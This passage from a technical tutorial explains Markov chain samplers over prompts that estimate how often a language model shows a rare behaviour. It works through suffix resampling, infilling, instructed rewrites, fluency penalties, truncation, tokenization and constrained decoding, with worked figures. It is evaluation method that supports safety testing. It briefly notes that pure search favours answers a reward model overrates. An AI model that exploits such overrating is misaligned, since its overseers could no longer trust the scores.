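| Independent samples, unweighted vote | 62.3% |
| Independent samples, vote weighted by exp(s/T) | 59.2% |
| Independent sample with the highest score | 53.5% |

The weighted vote is importance sampling for the same tilted distribution, so comparing it with the chain shows how much the chain itself contributes. About two thirds of the difference comes from the instruction-following benchmark. On the other four, the chain averages about 65% and the weighted vote about 62%. The last row illustrates a risk of pure search, where the highest-scoring answer is often one that the reward model overrates. None of these figures measures whether the chain produced answers in the right proportions.

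A chain generates about half as many tokens as independent sampling does for the same number of samples, because the average cut falls in the middle of the text. But its steps must run one after another, and each needs a new score. In the translation experiments, a set of 2,000 source texts took about six hours with the chain and one hour with independent sampling.

Faria and Smith chose T so that the chain accepted about half its proposals, which was possible only because their tilt was mild. Suppose the scores under p follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and every cut falls before the first token, so each proposal rewrites the whole text. At T = σ, the tilt raises the average score by one standard deviation, and the chain accepts 48% of rewrites. A one-in-a-million score lies 4.75 standard deviations above the average under p. To centre the tilted distribution on that score, T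 must be σ/4.75, and the chain then accepts about one complete rewrite in 1,300. Later cuts have a higher acceptance rate because they change less of the text. In the translation experiments, the accepted cuts were concentrated near the end of the sentence.

### When another model or temperature writes the suffix

The cancellation requires the suffix to come from exactly the distribution that defines p. If a different model m writes it, the ratio becomes

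r = exp((s(x') − s(x))/T) × n/n' × p(b'|a)/p(b|a) × m(b|a)/m(b'|a)

The chain now has to score both suffixes under both models, but m can be a model trained to write high-scoring suffixes, which the chain would accept more often. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) keeps both proposal probabilities in the ratio so that it can use any language model and any sampling method to write the suffix.

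The same formula applies when p's own model writes the suffix at a different sampling temperature, τ, which is separate from the T of the tilted distribution. Sampling at τ raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Faria, Agrawal and colleagues used τ = 0.8, which makes likely tokens more likely. Suppose the old suffix has log-probability −30 under p and the new one −25, and ignore the rescaling for now. The new suffix is then exp(5) times as probable as the old one under p, and exp(6.25) times as probable under the proposal. Together, these ratios multiply r by exp(5 − 6.25), or 0.29, which offsets the proposal's bias towards probable text.

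The rescaling matters in practice because it happens at every token and depends on the text so far. Karan and Du illustrate this with two-token texts. Suppose the only possible texts are "ab", "ba" and "bb", with probabilities in the ratio 8 : 5 : 5. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives 64 : 25 : 25, so 56% of texts begin with "a". Sampling token by token at τ = 0.5 squares the first token's odds of 8 to 10, so only 39% begin with "a". A chain must therefore use the probabilities from the token-by-token procedure. One run of the model gives these probabilities for any τ, if it returns the full distribution at each position.

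Many systems also restrict sampling to a shortlist of the most probable tokens. If the old suffix contains a token outside the shortlist, the reverse move has probability zero and the chain must reject the rewrite. Such a proposal can never produce a text that requires an unlisted token, even if p gives that text positive probability.

We can also define p as the adjusted model, including its temperature and shortlist. All the terms then cancel again, but the estimate is a probability under the adjusted p. This is reasonable if simulated users write their prompts with the same settings, but it can make unusual prompts look much rarer than they are under the unadjusted model.

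### Rewriting the middle

Suffix resampling cannot change an early word without replacing everything after it. *Infilling* rewrites a span in the middle and keeps the text on both sides. Dorman and colleagues suggest it as a better proposal for longer texts.

Let the text be a, b, c, where b is the span to replace, and suppose that the new span b' has the same length. If p writes b' from the earlier text a alone, the probabilities of the two spans cancel but those of the later text do not:

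r = exp((s(x') − s(x))/T) × p(c|a, b')/p(c|a, b)

The last factor measures how well the unchanged ending follows the new span. If the ending's log-probability falls from −40 to −46, the factor is exp(−6), or about 0.25%. Such drops are likely to be common, because p generates the span without conditioning on the ending.

A model trained to fill gaps can take both sides into account. If m(b'|a, c) is its probability of writing b', the ratio is

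r = exp((s(x') − s(x))/T) × [p(b'|a) p(c|a, b') / m(b'|a, c)] / [p(b|a) p(c|a, b) / m(b|a, c)]

If m matched p's conditional distribution for the span exactly, the two brackets would be equal and only the score would remain. But computing that distribution means summing over every possible span, which is feasible only for a single token or a very small vocabulary. A trained model approximates it, and its errors add up over the span. If m overestimates the new span's log-probability, relative to the old span's, by 0.5 per token, the acceptance ratio for a ten-token replacement is multiplied by exp(−5), or about 0.007. Short spans are therefore easier to replace than long ones.

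If the new span can have a different length, the ratio also needs a factor for the choice of span. When the chain chooses uniformly among all possible spans, this factor is the number of spans in x divided by the number in x'.

*Mix and Match* (2022) uses single-token spans drawn from BERT, as in the masked-model chains described earlier. In *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (2023), Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues show how this limits a chain whose target is Shakespearean English. To turn "How are you?" into "How art thou?", a chain that changes one word at a time has to pass through an ungrammatical sentence such as "How art you?", which the test would probably reject. A two-word infill avoids this by changing both words in one step.

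### Free rewrites by an instructed model

A more flexible way to propose a rewrite is to give a language model the current text and an instruction, such as "rewrite this sentence in the style of Shakespeare". The model can change the word order, the length and any number of words at once. *Textual Bayes* (Ross et al., 2025) uses proposals of this general kind in a Markov chain over prompts to find which prompts a set of training data supports.

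Nothing in the proposal ratio cancels automatically here, because the probability of a rewrite depends on the whole old text. The sampler therefore has to compute the full correction, φ(x|x')/φ(x'|x). The denominator is the probability of the rewrite the model just wrote. To find φ(x|x'), the sampler replaces x with x' in the instruction, runs the model over the old text x, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. This takes only one run because the model doesn't have to generate anything, but the interface must return probabilities for text that the user supplies.

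The result is often tiny. Suppose the instruction is to improve a prompt's wording. The model turns a clumsy prompt x into a clear prompt x' with log-probability −20. Given the clear prompt and the same instruction, it would produce the clumsy one with log-probability −35. The correction is

exp(−35 − (−20)) = exp(−15) ≈ 0.0000003

This multiplies the acceptance ratio by about 3 in 10 million, so the target probability has to rise by a factor of about 3.3 million for r to reach 1. If p gives both prompts the same probability, the score has to rise by 15T. A clearer prompt is usually more probable under p, which offsets part of the correction, but seldom by the right amount.

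The imbalance arises because many clumsy prompts can be rewritten into the same clear one, and the reverse move has to recover one particular clumsy prompt. A neutral instruction such as "paraphrase this" reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. If the paraphrase drops a five-digit order number, the reverse move has to reproduce the digits by chance, with a probability of about one in 100,000.

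If the model writes out its reasoning before the rewrite, the probability of x' is a sum over every piece of reasoning that could have led to it. Nobody can compute that sum exactly for a realistic model.

### What an uncorrected rewriter samples

Forristal and colleagues give the correct ratio but use a different one in their experiments. Their rewriter, Google's Flan-T5-XXL, often copied its input unchanged, which slowed the chain. They therefore replaced φ(x|x'), the probability of returning to the old text, with φ(x|x), the probability of copying it. The chain then accepts changes more readily, but they acknowledge that it loses the usual guarantee of convergence to the target.

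To see what can go wrong, suppose two texts, A and B, have equal target probability. The rewriter turns A into B 20% of the time and B into A 1% of the time, and otherwise copies its input.

| Acceptance rule | Long-run share of time at A (target: 50%) | Average steps before leaving A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ratio | 50% | 100 |
| Copying probability instead of the reverse probability | 4.8% | 5 |
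| No correction for the proposal | 4.8% | 5 |
| Correct ratio, with copies excluded | 50% | 1 |

In this example, the substitution has the same effect as dropping the correction. The chain accepts every change, so the rewriter's bias toward B determines the result. The method in the last row speeds up the chain without this bias. The sampler discards copies before the acceptance test and draws again until the text changes, which divides φ(x'|x) by 1 − φ(x|x) and φ(x|x') by 1 − φ(x'|x'). Computing each copying probability takes one extra run. The gain is unusually large here because there is only one other text to move to.

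Forristal and colleagues compared their sampler with exact samples in one case. The target was LLaMA-7B's distribution of paraphrases of a fixed sentence, which they could also sample directly. After 10 steps of their chain, the average log-probability was closer to that of the exact samples than after 130 steps of the single-token method from *Mix and Match*. Neither chain matched the exact samples' average, and 10 steps are too few to show a chain's long-run distribution.

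The method also worked well for rewriting text in a given style, converting 91% of informal sentences to formal ones, compared with 8% for *Mix and Match*. Much of the improvement came from the stronger rewriter, since keeping the best of 100 rewrites from Flan-T5-XXL converted 88%. Forristal and colleagues also ran ten chains for each sentence and kept only the best result, so the task did not depend on sampling in the right proportions.

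*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) leaves both the forward and reverse proposal probabilities out of its acceptance rule. Its states are hypotheses written in ordinary language, and a language model revises each one after receiving examples of its errors. The chain accepts a revision according to how much better it explains the current batch of data. This is a sensible way to improve hypotheses, but it does not generally sample them in proportion to their probability given the data.

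When the correction is missing, the long-run distribution depends on what the rewriter would do by itself. Suppose that a chain which accepts every rewrite satisfies detailed balance with respect to some distribution μ. If the test then uses only the ratio exp((s(x') − s(x))/T), the chain samples in proportion to

μ(x) exp(s(x)/T)

For suffix resampling at a fixed length, μ is p, so this is the tilted distribution. For an instructed model, μ is unknown, and the rewriter may not satisfy detailed balance with respect to any distribution. In that case, as with the other unfaithful samplers, the chain's samples cannot be used to estimate probabilities.

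### Making free rewrites easier to reverse

One remedy is to give each instruction an opposite, such as "make this more formal" and "make this less formal", and record the current instruction as part of the chain's state. Before each step, the chain draws an instruction e at random. After rewriting x as x', it replaces e with its opposite, ē, which is the instruction that would undo the change. If the chain draws all instructions equally often, and m(x'|x, e) is the probability of the rewrite under instruction e, the ratio is

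r = π(x')/π(x) × m(x|x', ē)/m(x'|x, e)

In the earlier example, an instruction to make the wording clumsier might raise the reverse log-probability from −35 to −24. The correction would then be exp(−4), or about 1 in 55, instead of 3 in 10 million. Recording the instruction also saves computation, because φ(x'|x) would otherwise be an average over all the instructions that could have produced x'. With a list of 50 instructions, computing that average would take 50 runs in each direction.

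Another option is to pass the text through a short summary. The chain draws a summary z of the current text with probability g(z|x), and a model then writes x' from the summary alone with probability w(x'|z). With z recorded as part of the state, the ratio is

r = π(x')/π(x) × g(z|x')/g(z|x) × w(x|z)/w(x'|z)

A good summary fits both texts about equally well, so the middle factor stays near 1. The last factor still penalises details of the old text that the summary leaves out. A more detailed summary makes those details easier to recover but also keeps x' closer to x, so the chain moves more slowly.

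A chain that mostly uses suffix resampling can also propose some free rewrites. This mixture is as valid as the earlier one of gradient and uniform proposals, and the occasional accepted rewrite can change an opening that suffix resampling would seldom replace. The chain can skip the correction during burn-in if it discards those steps and uses only corrected moves afterwards.

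## Keeping sampled prompts fluent and correctly weighted

Researchers usually want each sampled prompt to read like text a person might write, and they want prompts to appear in the proportions set by the target distribution. A chain can meet either requirement without meeting the other. For example, an uncorrected rewriter returns fluent prompts in the wrong proportions, while another chain may sample in the correct proportions but return gibberish.

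### Where fluency comes from

The acceptance test only ensures that the chain samples prompts in the correct proportions. In the long run, the samples are fluent because of p, which enters the acceptance ratio through p(x')/p(x). A fluent proposal only reduces the number of candidates the chain rejects.

If text drawn from p is not fluent, a correct chain returns incoherent prompts. Wu and Hilton drew tokens independently, and one of their English prompts contains the words "is invent School not found from". Proposing replacements with a language model would not make such prompts more readable in the long run, because the acceptance test would reject enough readable candidates to restore the proportions under p.

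Even when p is mostly fluent, the sampled prompts can be mostly gibberish. Suppose 99.9% of prompts under p are ordinary sentences, which trigger the behaviour one time in ten million, and 0.1% are garbled, which trigger it one time in a hundred. Garbled triggers then have a total probability of about 10⁻⁵ and fluent ones about 10⁻⁷, so 99% of the prompts that a correct chain returns for the level set target are garbled. These samples are correct, because a prompt drawn from p that triggers the behaviour is probably garbled.

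For comparison with their Markov chain over questions, Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran a gradient-guided search that left p out of the objective and maximised only the probability of the given answer. It found strings of unrelated fragments that predicted the answer better than the real questions did. When they added log p to the objective and started from random tokens, the search still produced gibberish, such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". This new objective was the logarithm of the Markov chain's target, so the search had failed to reach the fluent questions that the target favours.

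The chain's questions were much more readable than those from the searches, and a language model acting as judge preferred them for 329 of 371 answers. However, the chain had started from fluent questions and the searches in this comparison had not. When the search with log p also started from fluent questions, it came close to the chain on both fluency and the answer's probability. Some of the chain's questions were not fluent either, such as "was the and fought in ww1 together too?"

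### Perplexity penalties

A common way to encourage fluency is to subtract a penalty from the score. Let m be a language model and λ the weight of the penalty, and replace s(x) with s(x) + λ log m(x). The tilted distribution becomes proportional to

p(x) × m(x)^(λ/T) × exp(s(x)/T)

If p is uniform over token sequences, this equals the tilted distribution for prompts drawn from m only when λ = T. With λ = 2T, the chain samples as if prompts came from the squared probabilities of m, rescaled to sum to 1. The right λ also depends on how the penalty measures fluency. Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token, so penalizing it divides log m(x) by the prompt's length, and λ must be 20T for 20-token prompts. A penalty on perplexity itself does not correspond to any power of m.

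When p is already a language model and the penalty uses the same model, fluency counts twice. Suppose p gives 1,000 ordinary prompts a total probability of 99.9%, split evenly, and 1,000 odd prompts the remaining 0.1%. Only the odd prompts trigger the behaviour, so its probability is one in a thousand. With λ = T, the penalty squares every probability. Each odd prompt goes from 999 times less likely than an ordinary one to almost a million times less likely. If we treat the squared distribution as the prompt distribution, the estimate falls to one in a million. Even if the chain samples correctly, this estimate describes a different population of prompts. A heavy penalty also favours repetitive text, to which language models often assign very high probability.

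Sampling with the penalty still allows an estimate of the probability under the original p, but the weights must then correct for the penalty. If λ = T and two prompts have equal scores but log-probabilities that differ by 10, their weights differ by a factor of about 22,000, so a few samples can dominate the estimate.

A hard cutoff is easier to interpret. The researcher restricts p to prompts whose perplexity is below a fixed limit, and the chain rejects any candidate above it. The remaining prompts keep their relative probabilities, so the result is the behaviour's probability given that the prompt is fluent. In the earlier example, a cutoff that removed all the garbled prompts would give one in ten million. Multiplying this by the fraction of all prompts that are fluent, which plain sampling can measure, gives the probability that a prompt is both fluent and a trigger.

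### What truncation removes

Top-k and top-p sampling are two common ways to shortlist tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens at each position. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 0.9. (The p is that threshold, not the prompt distribution.) Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. A truncated proposal can easily break the irreducibility that Karan and Du require.

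Suppose a suffix-resampling chain uses top-50 proposals and starts from a real user's prompt whose twelfth token is outside the top 50 at that position. The chain has to reject every rewrite that deletes this token, so the first twelve tokens can never change. A chain that starts from a prompt without such tokens can never reach a prompt that contains one. The two chains therefore converge to different distributions, even though they have the same target and proposal.

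Human writing often contains tokens that truncated sampling excludes. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked books, news and Wikipedia articles against five open models. On average, top-50 sampling excluded 8.1% of the human-written tokens and top-10 sampling excluded 18.1%. Top-p sampling excluded 8.0% at a threshold of 0.9 and 3.9% at 0.95. If each token had an independent 8% chance of exclusion, the proposal could produce only 19% of human-written 20-token prompts. In a chain started from a human-written prompt of that length, only nine tokens on average could ever change. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that exclusions within a passage can depend on each other, so these two estimates are rough.

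In a separate analysis with GPT-2, truncation disproportionately removed content words. This matters because rare behaviours may well depend on unusual words. A rule that keeps every token with probability above 0.0003 did better than top-p sampling at 0.9, but still excluded 4.2%.

Truncation also changes the relative probabilities of the texts that remain. If the shortlist holds 99% of the probability at one position and 40% at another, rescaling barely changes the token probabilities at the first position but multiplies those at the second by 2.5. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Kempton and Burrell that found this distortion is large. *A Probability--Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) avoids it by rescaling whole texts instead of single tokens, and samples from the result with a Metropolis-Hastings chain. When truncation affects only the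 proposal, the acceptance test corrects the distortion.

The sampler can recover the lost texts by drawing each token from a mixture, for example 95% from the shortlist and 5% from the model's full distribution. It can then propose any text that p allows, and it can compute the mixture's probabilities from the same model outputs. But a token outside the shortlist is still 20 times less likely under this proposal than under p, so the chain seldom reaches a prompt that contains one, and when it does, it tends to stay there for a long time.

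### Token sequences that no text produces

A chain edits tokens, but people send text, which a tokenizer converts into tokens. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which splits text into bytes and merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order, so each text has exactly one *canonical* token sequence. Many other sequences decode to the same text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports hundreds for "Hello, world" alone. These non-canonical sequences never appear in training, but the model still gives them positive probability.

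A single token swap can produce a sequence that the tokenizer would never output. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "thx" as two tokens, "th" and "x". If a chain replaces "x" with "e", the sequence becomes "th" followed by "e". This decodes to "the", which the tokenizer always encodes as a single token. Anyone who copies the prompt into a chat window therefore gives the model a different sequence, one token shorter than the one the chain scored.

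The score may differ after this change. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three instruction-tuned models randomly split versions of the questions in 20 benchmarks. The models kept 93.4%, 87.7% and 73.1% of their normal performance on average, so they usually still understood the text. But the third model's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 77.0% to 39.6%. Models without instruction tuning often produced misspelled nonsense when the input was split into single characters. One misplaced split is a much smaller change, but a rare behaviour may depend on such a detail. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that the effect varies by language.

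Non-canonical sequences can also distort the probability estimate. They should have probability zero if p is meant to describe text that users type, but an ordinary language model gives them some weight. Vieira and colleagues prove that removing them lowers the model's average loss on real text by −log₂ Z bits, where Z is the probability that the model generates a canonical sequence. They measured reductions of 1.9 bits for the smallest GPT-2 and 1.4 bits for Llama-3.1-8B, which imply that only about 27% and 38% of generated texts, respectively, were entirely canonical. These texts were often long, up to 1,024 tokens for GPT-2, and a short prompt has fewer places for a wrong split.

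The simplest remedy is to restrict the target to canonical sequences by setting r to zero for every other candidate. As Vieira and colleagues point out, only this restriction removes the other sequences while preserving the relative probabilities of the canonical ones. It is hard to apply in ordinary generation, where exact sampling means discarding whole texts until one is canonical. A Markov chain only needs to check each candidate, because Z cancels from the acceptance ratio. As with the level set target, the restriction can block the chain's paths between prompts, so the chain may need moves that change several tokens together.

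The sampler checks whether a candidate is canonical by decoding its tokens into text, encoding the text again and comparing the result with the original sequence. For pure byte-pair encoding, Vieira and colleagues prove that a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is, so the sampler needs to check at most two pairs after swapping one token. Real tokenizers complicate this because they first split text at places such as spaces and punctuation. In GPT-2, for example, two single-newline tokens in a row are canonical in some contexts but not in others. The full check with the real tokenizer is therefore safer, and it takes very little time compared with running the model. It should compare bytes, because software libraries often hide errors when a token contains only part of a character.

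Replacing each candidate with its canonical version doesn't improve efficiency here. In the example, "th" and "e" would become the single token "the". A chain that only swaps single tokens cannot turn "the" back into "th" and "x", so the reverse move has probability zero and the correct test rejects the candidate anyway.

### Keeping every sample valid

Some prompts must have a particular form, such as a valid database query. *Constrained decoding* enforces this during generation by removing every token that would make the text invalid and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. This distorts the model's distribution over valid prompts because the rescaling doesn't account for how likely the model was to complete each prefix validly.

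*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a model writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The valid strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so each should have probability 1/17. Constrained decoding chooses 0 as the first digit half the time and then has to continue with zeros, so it produces 00000 with probability 1/2.

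*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) corrects this with a Markov chain. The chain starts from a text produced by constrained decoding and then uses suffix resampling, generating each new suffix with constrained decoding as well. Every candidate is valid, so every sample is valid however early the chain stops.

The acceptance ratio measures exactly what constrained decoding ignores. For a suffix b, let A(b) be the product, over its positions, of the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. Constrained decoding writes b with probability p(b|a)/A(b), where a is the kept text. For a new suffix b' and uniformly chosen cuts, the language-model terms cancel and leave

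r = A(b')/A(b) × n/n'

where n and n' are the old and new lengths, as in ordinary suffix resampling.

In the binary example, A is 1/16 for 00000, because only one of two equally likely digits was allowed at each of the last four positions. A is 1 for the other strings. If every step rewrites the whole string, the chain always accepts a move away from 00000 but accepts a move to it with probability 1/16. The probability of 00000 falls from 50% at the start to 26.6% after one step and 6.9% after five, close to the target of 5.9%.

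Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the chain converges if it sometimes rewrites the whole text and constrained decoding can produce every valid text. Their listed settings include top-p sampling at 0.9, which conflicts with the second condition, so the chain they ran may not have been able to reach every valid text. They also prove that the chain's total variation distance from the target distribution never increases. This holds for any chain that has the target as a stationary distribution, and it does not show how fast the distance falls.

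The researchers tested three ways of choosing the cut on 36 tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target. Compared with constrained decoding, ten steps lowered the divergence by an average factor of 2.11 with uniform cuts, 2.42 with cuts that favoured positions where the model was uncertain, and 5.07 when every step rewrote the whole text. These factors are approximate because the researchers could estimate the target only from the texts they had sampled.

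They also used the samples to fuzz SQLite, a database engine, and libxml2, a library that reads XML files. Fuzzing looks for bugs by running a program on many automatically varied inputs. Each method supplied 100 starting files for a fuzzer, which ran for an hour in each of five trials. The table gives the average share of each program's branches (the alternative paths in its code) that the fuzzer reached.

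| Source of the starting files | SQLite | libxml2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings from the grammar, no language model | 25.0% | 8.5% |
| Constrained decoding | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| Chain, whole text rewritten | 32.4% | 12.0% |
| Chain, uniform cuts | 32.9% | 12.2% |
| Chain, cuts at uncertain positions | 33.7% | 12.8% |

The chains ran for ten steps per file, so each file took more computation than with constrained decoding. Plain sampling was impractical because only 2 of 500 SQLite files from the model were valid. Among the three chains, those closer to the target had lower coverage, although the differences were small. Coverage therefore shows that the files were useful, but not that they appeared in the right proportions.

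*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a chain has no principled stopping rule and that its early samples can be badly biased. The paper's method instead draws samples from the model and records every invalid prefix it finds, so that later attempts avoid them. Each valid text it returns is an exact, independent sample, but in the paper's fuzzing tests the method still rejected 70% to 95% of attempts after 100 samples.

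Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to predict whether an unfinished text will end up valid, and use its predictions to adjust constrained decoding. Across the grammars they tested, this reduced the divergence by a factor of about four to five and increased running time by at most 25%. The Markov chain took 2.4 to 20 times as long per valid sample as this method. The learned adjustment is approximate, but a chain could use the adjusted decoding as its proposal and correct the remaining error with its acceptance test.

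All these methods need a constraint that a program can check on unfinished text. Grammars and canonical tokenisation meet this requirement, but a rare behaviour usually does not, because the model has to read the whole prompt before anyone knows its score. For rare prompts, constrained decoding can therefore enforce the prompt's form, while the score still has to enter through the acceptance test:

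r = exp((s(x') − s(x))/T) × A(b')/A(b) × n/n'

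## Acceptance rates and the cost of a step

A correct acceptance test determines a chain's long-run distribution, but not how many steps or model runs the chain needs to reach it. Researchers often judge a proposal by its acceptance rate, the share of proposed moves that the chain keeps, but a high rate can just mean that the moves are tiny. A suffix-resampling chain that always cut the prompt just before its last token would accept most rewrites but never change anything earlier. If it always rewrote the whole prompt, it would make large moves, but on a target centred on a one-in-a-million score it would accept only about one rewrite in 1,300. In the extreme case, the Gibbs chain stuck at "cat cat" has an acceptance rate of 100% and never moves.

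### Expected jump distance

A better measure is the average distance the chain moves per step, counting a rejection as zero. Sun, Dai and Schuurmans (2022), in *Optimal Scaling for Locally Balanced Proposals in Discrete Spaces*, define the *expected jump distance* as

J = Σ π(x) K(x'|x) d(x, x')

The sum runs over all pairs of texts, K(x'|x) is again the probability of a full step, and d is the number of positions at which the two texts differ. If every proposal changes exactly R tokens, J is R times the acceptance rate. A chain that proposes changing one token and accepts 15% of its proposals changes an average of 0.15 tokens per step. A chain that proposes changing ten tokens and accepts 3% changes an average of 0.3, so it is twice as fast by this measure despite its lower acceptance rate.

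Work on continuous spaces, such as *Optimal Scaling of Random-Walk Metropolis Algorithms on General Target Distributions* (2019), uses the squared distance. For token sequences encoded as one-hot grids, the squared distance is twice the number of tokens that differ.

Jump distance can mislead too. It measures only single steps, so a chain that keeps switching between "cat dog" and "dog cat" gets a high value without making progress. It also counts a changed comma as much as a changed trigger word. If the chain can insert tokens, edit distance is a better measure, because one insertion near the start shifts every later position.

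### Where 0.234 and 0.574 come from

For some chains, theory gives the acceptance rate at which jump distance is greatest. In continuous spaces, Gareth Roberts, Andrew Gelman and Walter Gilks derived a rate of 0.234 in 1997 for random-walk proposals, which ignore the target when choosing a direction. Roberts and Jeffrey Rosenthal derived 0.574 for gradient-informed proposals a year later. Sun and colleagues obtained the same two numbers for N binary variables. When a proposal flips R variables, the acceptance rate a is approximately

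random walk: a = 2Φ(−½ λ √R)

locally balanced: a = 2Φ(−½ λ R^(3/2) / N)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and λ is a constant that depends on the target and differs between the two formulas. The jump distance J is R × a, so a larger R makes each accepted move longer but acceptance rarer. For the random walk, substituting z = λ√R gives J = z² × 2Φ(−z/2) / λ². λ now only scales J, so J is largest at z ≈ 2.38 for every target, where the acceptance rate is 0.234. The same method gives an acceptance rate of 0.574 for the locally balanced proposal.

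The formulas also show how much a chain loses at other rates.

| Acceptance rate | Random walk: share of the best jump distance | Locally balanced: share of the best jump distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 36% |
| 23.4% | 100% | 67% |
| 57.4% | 55% | 100% |
| 90% | 4% | 58% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 14% |

A random walk that accepts 90% of its moves is much slower than one that accepts 10%. The locally balanced proposal is less sensitive to the acceptance rate, and loses at most about 5% of its efficiency at rates between 50% and 70%.

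As N grows, the best R stays roughly constant for a random walk but grows as N^(2/3) for a locally balanced proposal. Changing all N variables once therefore takes on the order of N steps with the random walk and N^(1/3) steps with the locally balanced proposal. *Bayesian computation* (2015) gives the same two orders for the number of steps in continuous spaces.

### Why the rates do not carry over to text

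The proof for locally balanced proposals assumes that the variables are independent, that none is nearly certain or evenly balanced, and that N tends to infinity. For random walks, Sun and colleagues prove the result only for almost flat targets and extend it to others by an argument they acknowledge is not rigorous. In their experiments, the predicted rates stayed fairly accurate when the variables were dependent. For example, the best rate for the locally balanced proposal on an Ising model was about 0.5. They believe the theory holds for any target without a phase transition, an abrupt change in which many variables become strongly correlated. *Counterexamples for optimal scaling of Metropolis-Hastings chains with rough target densities* (2019) constructs targets in continuous spaces for which the classical scaling is not optimal.

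Prompts violate nearly all of these assumptions. A prompt of 21 tokens is far from the limit of infinitely many variables. At each position, almost every token has a probability close to zero. The proof excludes such probabilities because they can make the acceptance rate vanish. Tokens also depend on each other, sometimes rigidly, as when two words must match.

A more basic problem is that a token chain may have no smaller step to take. Sun and colleagues ran into this limit with a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that defines a distribution over binary images. Flipping one randomly chosen pixel already had an acceptance rate below 0.234, and larger moves would have lowered it further. Nando Tezoh and colleagues faced the same limit with their chain over questions, which accepted about 2% of its edits, most of them to a single token.

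The rates also don't apply to proposals that ignore the text they replace. If every step rewrites the whole prompt from a fixed distribution, a higher acceptance rate means this distribution is closer to the target, and 100% is ideal. For prompts, the practical approach is to compare jump distances directly in short trial runs with several settings.

### Tuning during burn-in

If the proposal has an adjustable step size, the sampler can tune it automatically. After each burn-in step, Sun and colleagues add the acceptance probability minus 0.574 to the step size R, so R grows when the chain accepts too easily. Parulekar and Liu, whose chain moves through a model's activations, multiply their step size by exp(0.1 × (acceptance rate − 0.57)). The step grows by about 4% if the chain accepts everything and shrinks by about 6% if it accepts nothing. In *Adaptive Optimal Scaling of Metropolis-Hastings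 Algorithms Using the Robbins-Monro Process* (2010), Garthwaite, Fan and Sisson also estimate how large such adjustments should be, so the user doesn't have to choose.

As with discrete Langevin proposals, the step size has to stay fixed after burn-in, because choosing it based on the chain's current position can bias the samples. Suppose prompts A and B have equal target probability, and the chain switches between them with probability 1/2 at a large step size and 1/10 at a small one. With either step size fixed, the chain spends half its time at each prompt. But if the tuning rule tends to choose the small step size at A and the large one at B, the chain is up to five times as likely to leave B as to leave A, and can spend as much as five sixths of its time at A.

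Tuning the step size works only once the chain has reached the region it will sample. A step size that suits ordinary prompts may be too large for rare ones, and the acceptance rate usually falls further as the level L rises.

### Counting model calls

Steps also differ in how much computation they need. The table assumes that the sampler keeps its results for the current prompt and that scoring a prompt takes one forward pass of the model.

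| Move | New computation per step |
|---|---|
| Uniform or frequency-weighted swap | 1 forward pass |
| Swap drawn from a masked model | 1 forward pass, 1 run of the masked model |
| Gibbs step | 1 forward pass for every token in the vocabulary |
| Single-token gradient move | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Discrete Langevin move | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Suffix resampling | 1 forward pass, and writing about half the prompt |
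| Free rewrite | 1 forward pass, writing the whole prompt, and 1 run to score the reverse move |

Zhang and colleagues count a corrected discrete Langevin step as two gradients and two evaluations, which assumes that no results are stored. If p is a language model, most of these moves also require running p, although suffix resampling does not need a separate run to compute probabilities. Some scores need far more than one forward pass. If the score is the length of the model's response, for example, the model has to generate that response at every step, which can take much longer than any of the proposals.

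The fair way to compare proposals is by *effective samples per model call*. The effective sample size of a run is the number of independent draws that would estimate an average as precisely as the run does. If a chain takes τ steps to gain as much information as one independent draw, and each step uses c calls, it produces 1/(τc) effective samples per call. Suppose blind swaps have τ = 300 and c = 1, and gradient moves have τ = 50 and c = 3, counting a backward pass as two calls. The gradient chain is six times as efficient per step but only twice as efficient per call. The comparison also depends on which average the researcher wants, since the estimate of average prompt length may settle quickly while the estimate of the rare event's frequency does not.

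Measuring efficiency per unit of work can change the best step size. *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms* (2026) explains that in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, halving the step size ℓ doubles the number of steps needed to reach a proposal, so the best setting maximises ℓ, rather than ℓ², times the acceptance rate. Suffix resampling has a similar trade-off, because an early cut changes more tokens but also requires generating more text.

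Measurements by Sun and colleagues show how far the different measures can diverge. The last column divides effective samples by running time.

| Target | Sampler | Jump distance | Effective samples | Effective samples per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising model | Random, one flip | 0.64 | 12.1 | 0.16 |
| Ising model | Gradient, one flip | 1.00 | 14.1 | 0.13 |
| Ising model | Gradient, tuned number of flips | 96.2 | 821 | 6.6 |
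| Restricted Boltzmann machine | Random, one flip | 0.17 | 10.8 | 0.18 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | Gradient, one flip | 0.98 | 13.4 | 0.12 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | Gradient, tuned number of flips | 26.1 | 25.6 | 0.18 |

On the Ising model, the tuned gradient sampler was about 40 times as efficient as random flips per unit of time. On the Boltzmann machine, it moved about 150 times as far per step as random flips but was no more efficient per unit of time. A prompt distribution that depends on a transformer is probably more like the Boltzmann machine than the Ising model.

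### Screening proposals before running the model

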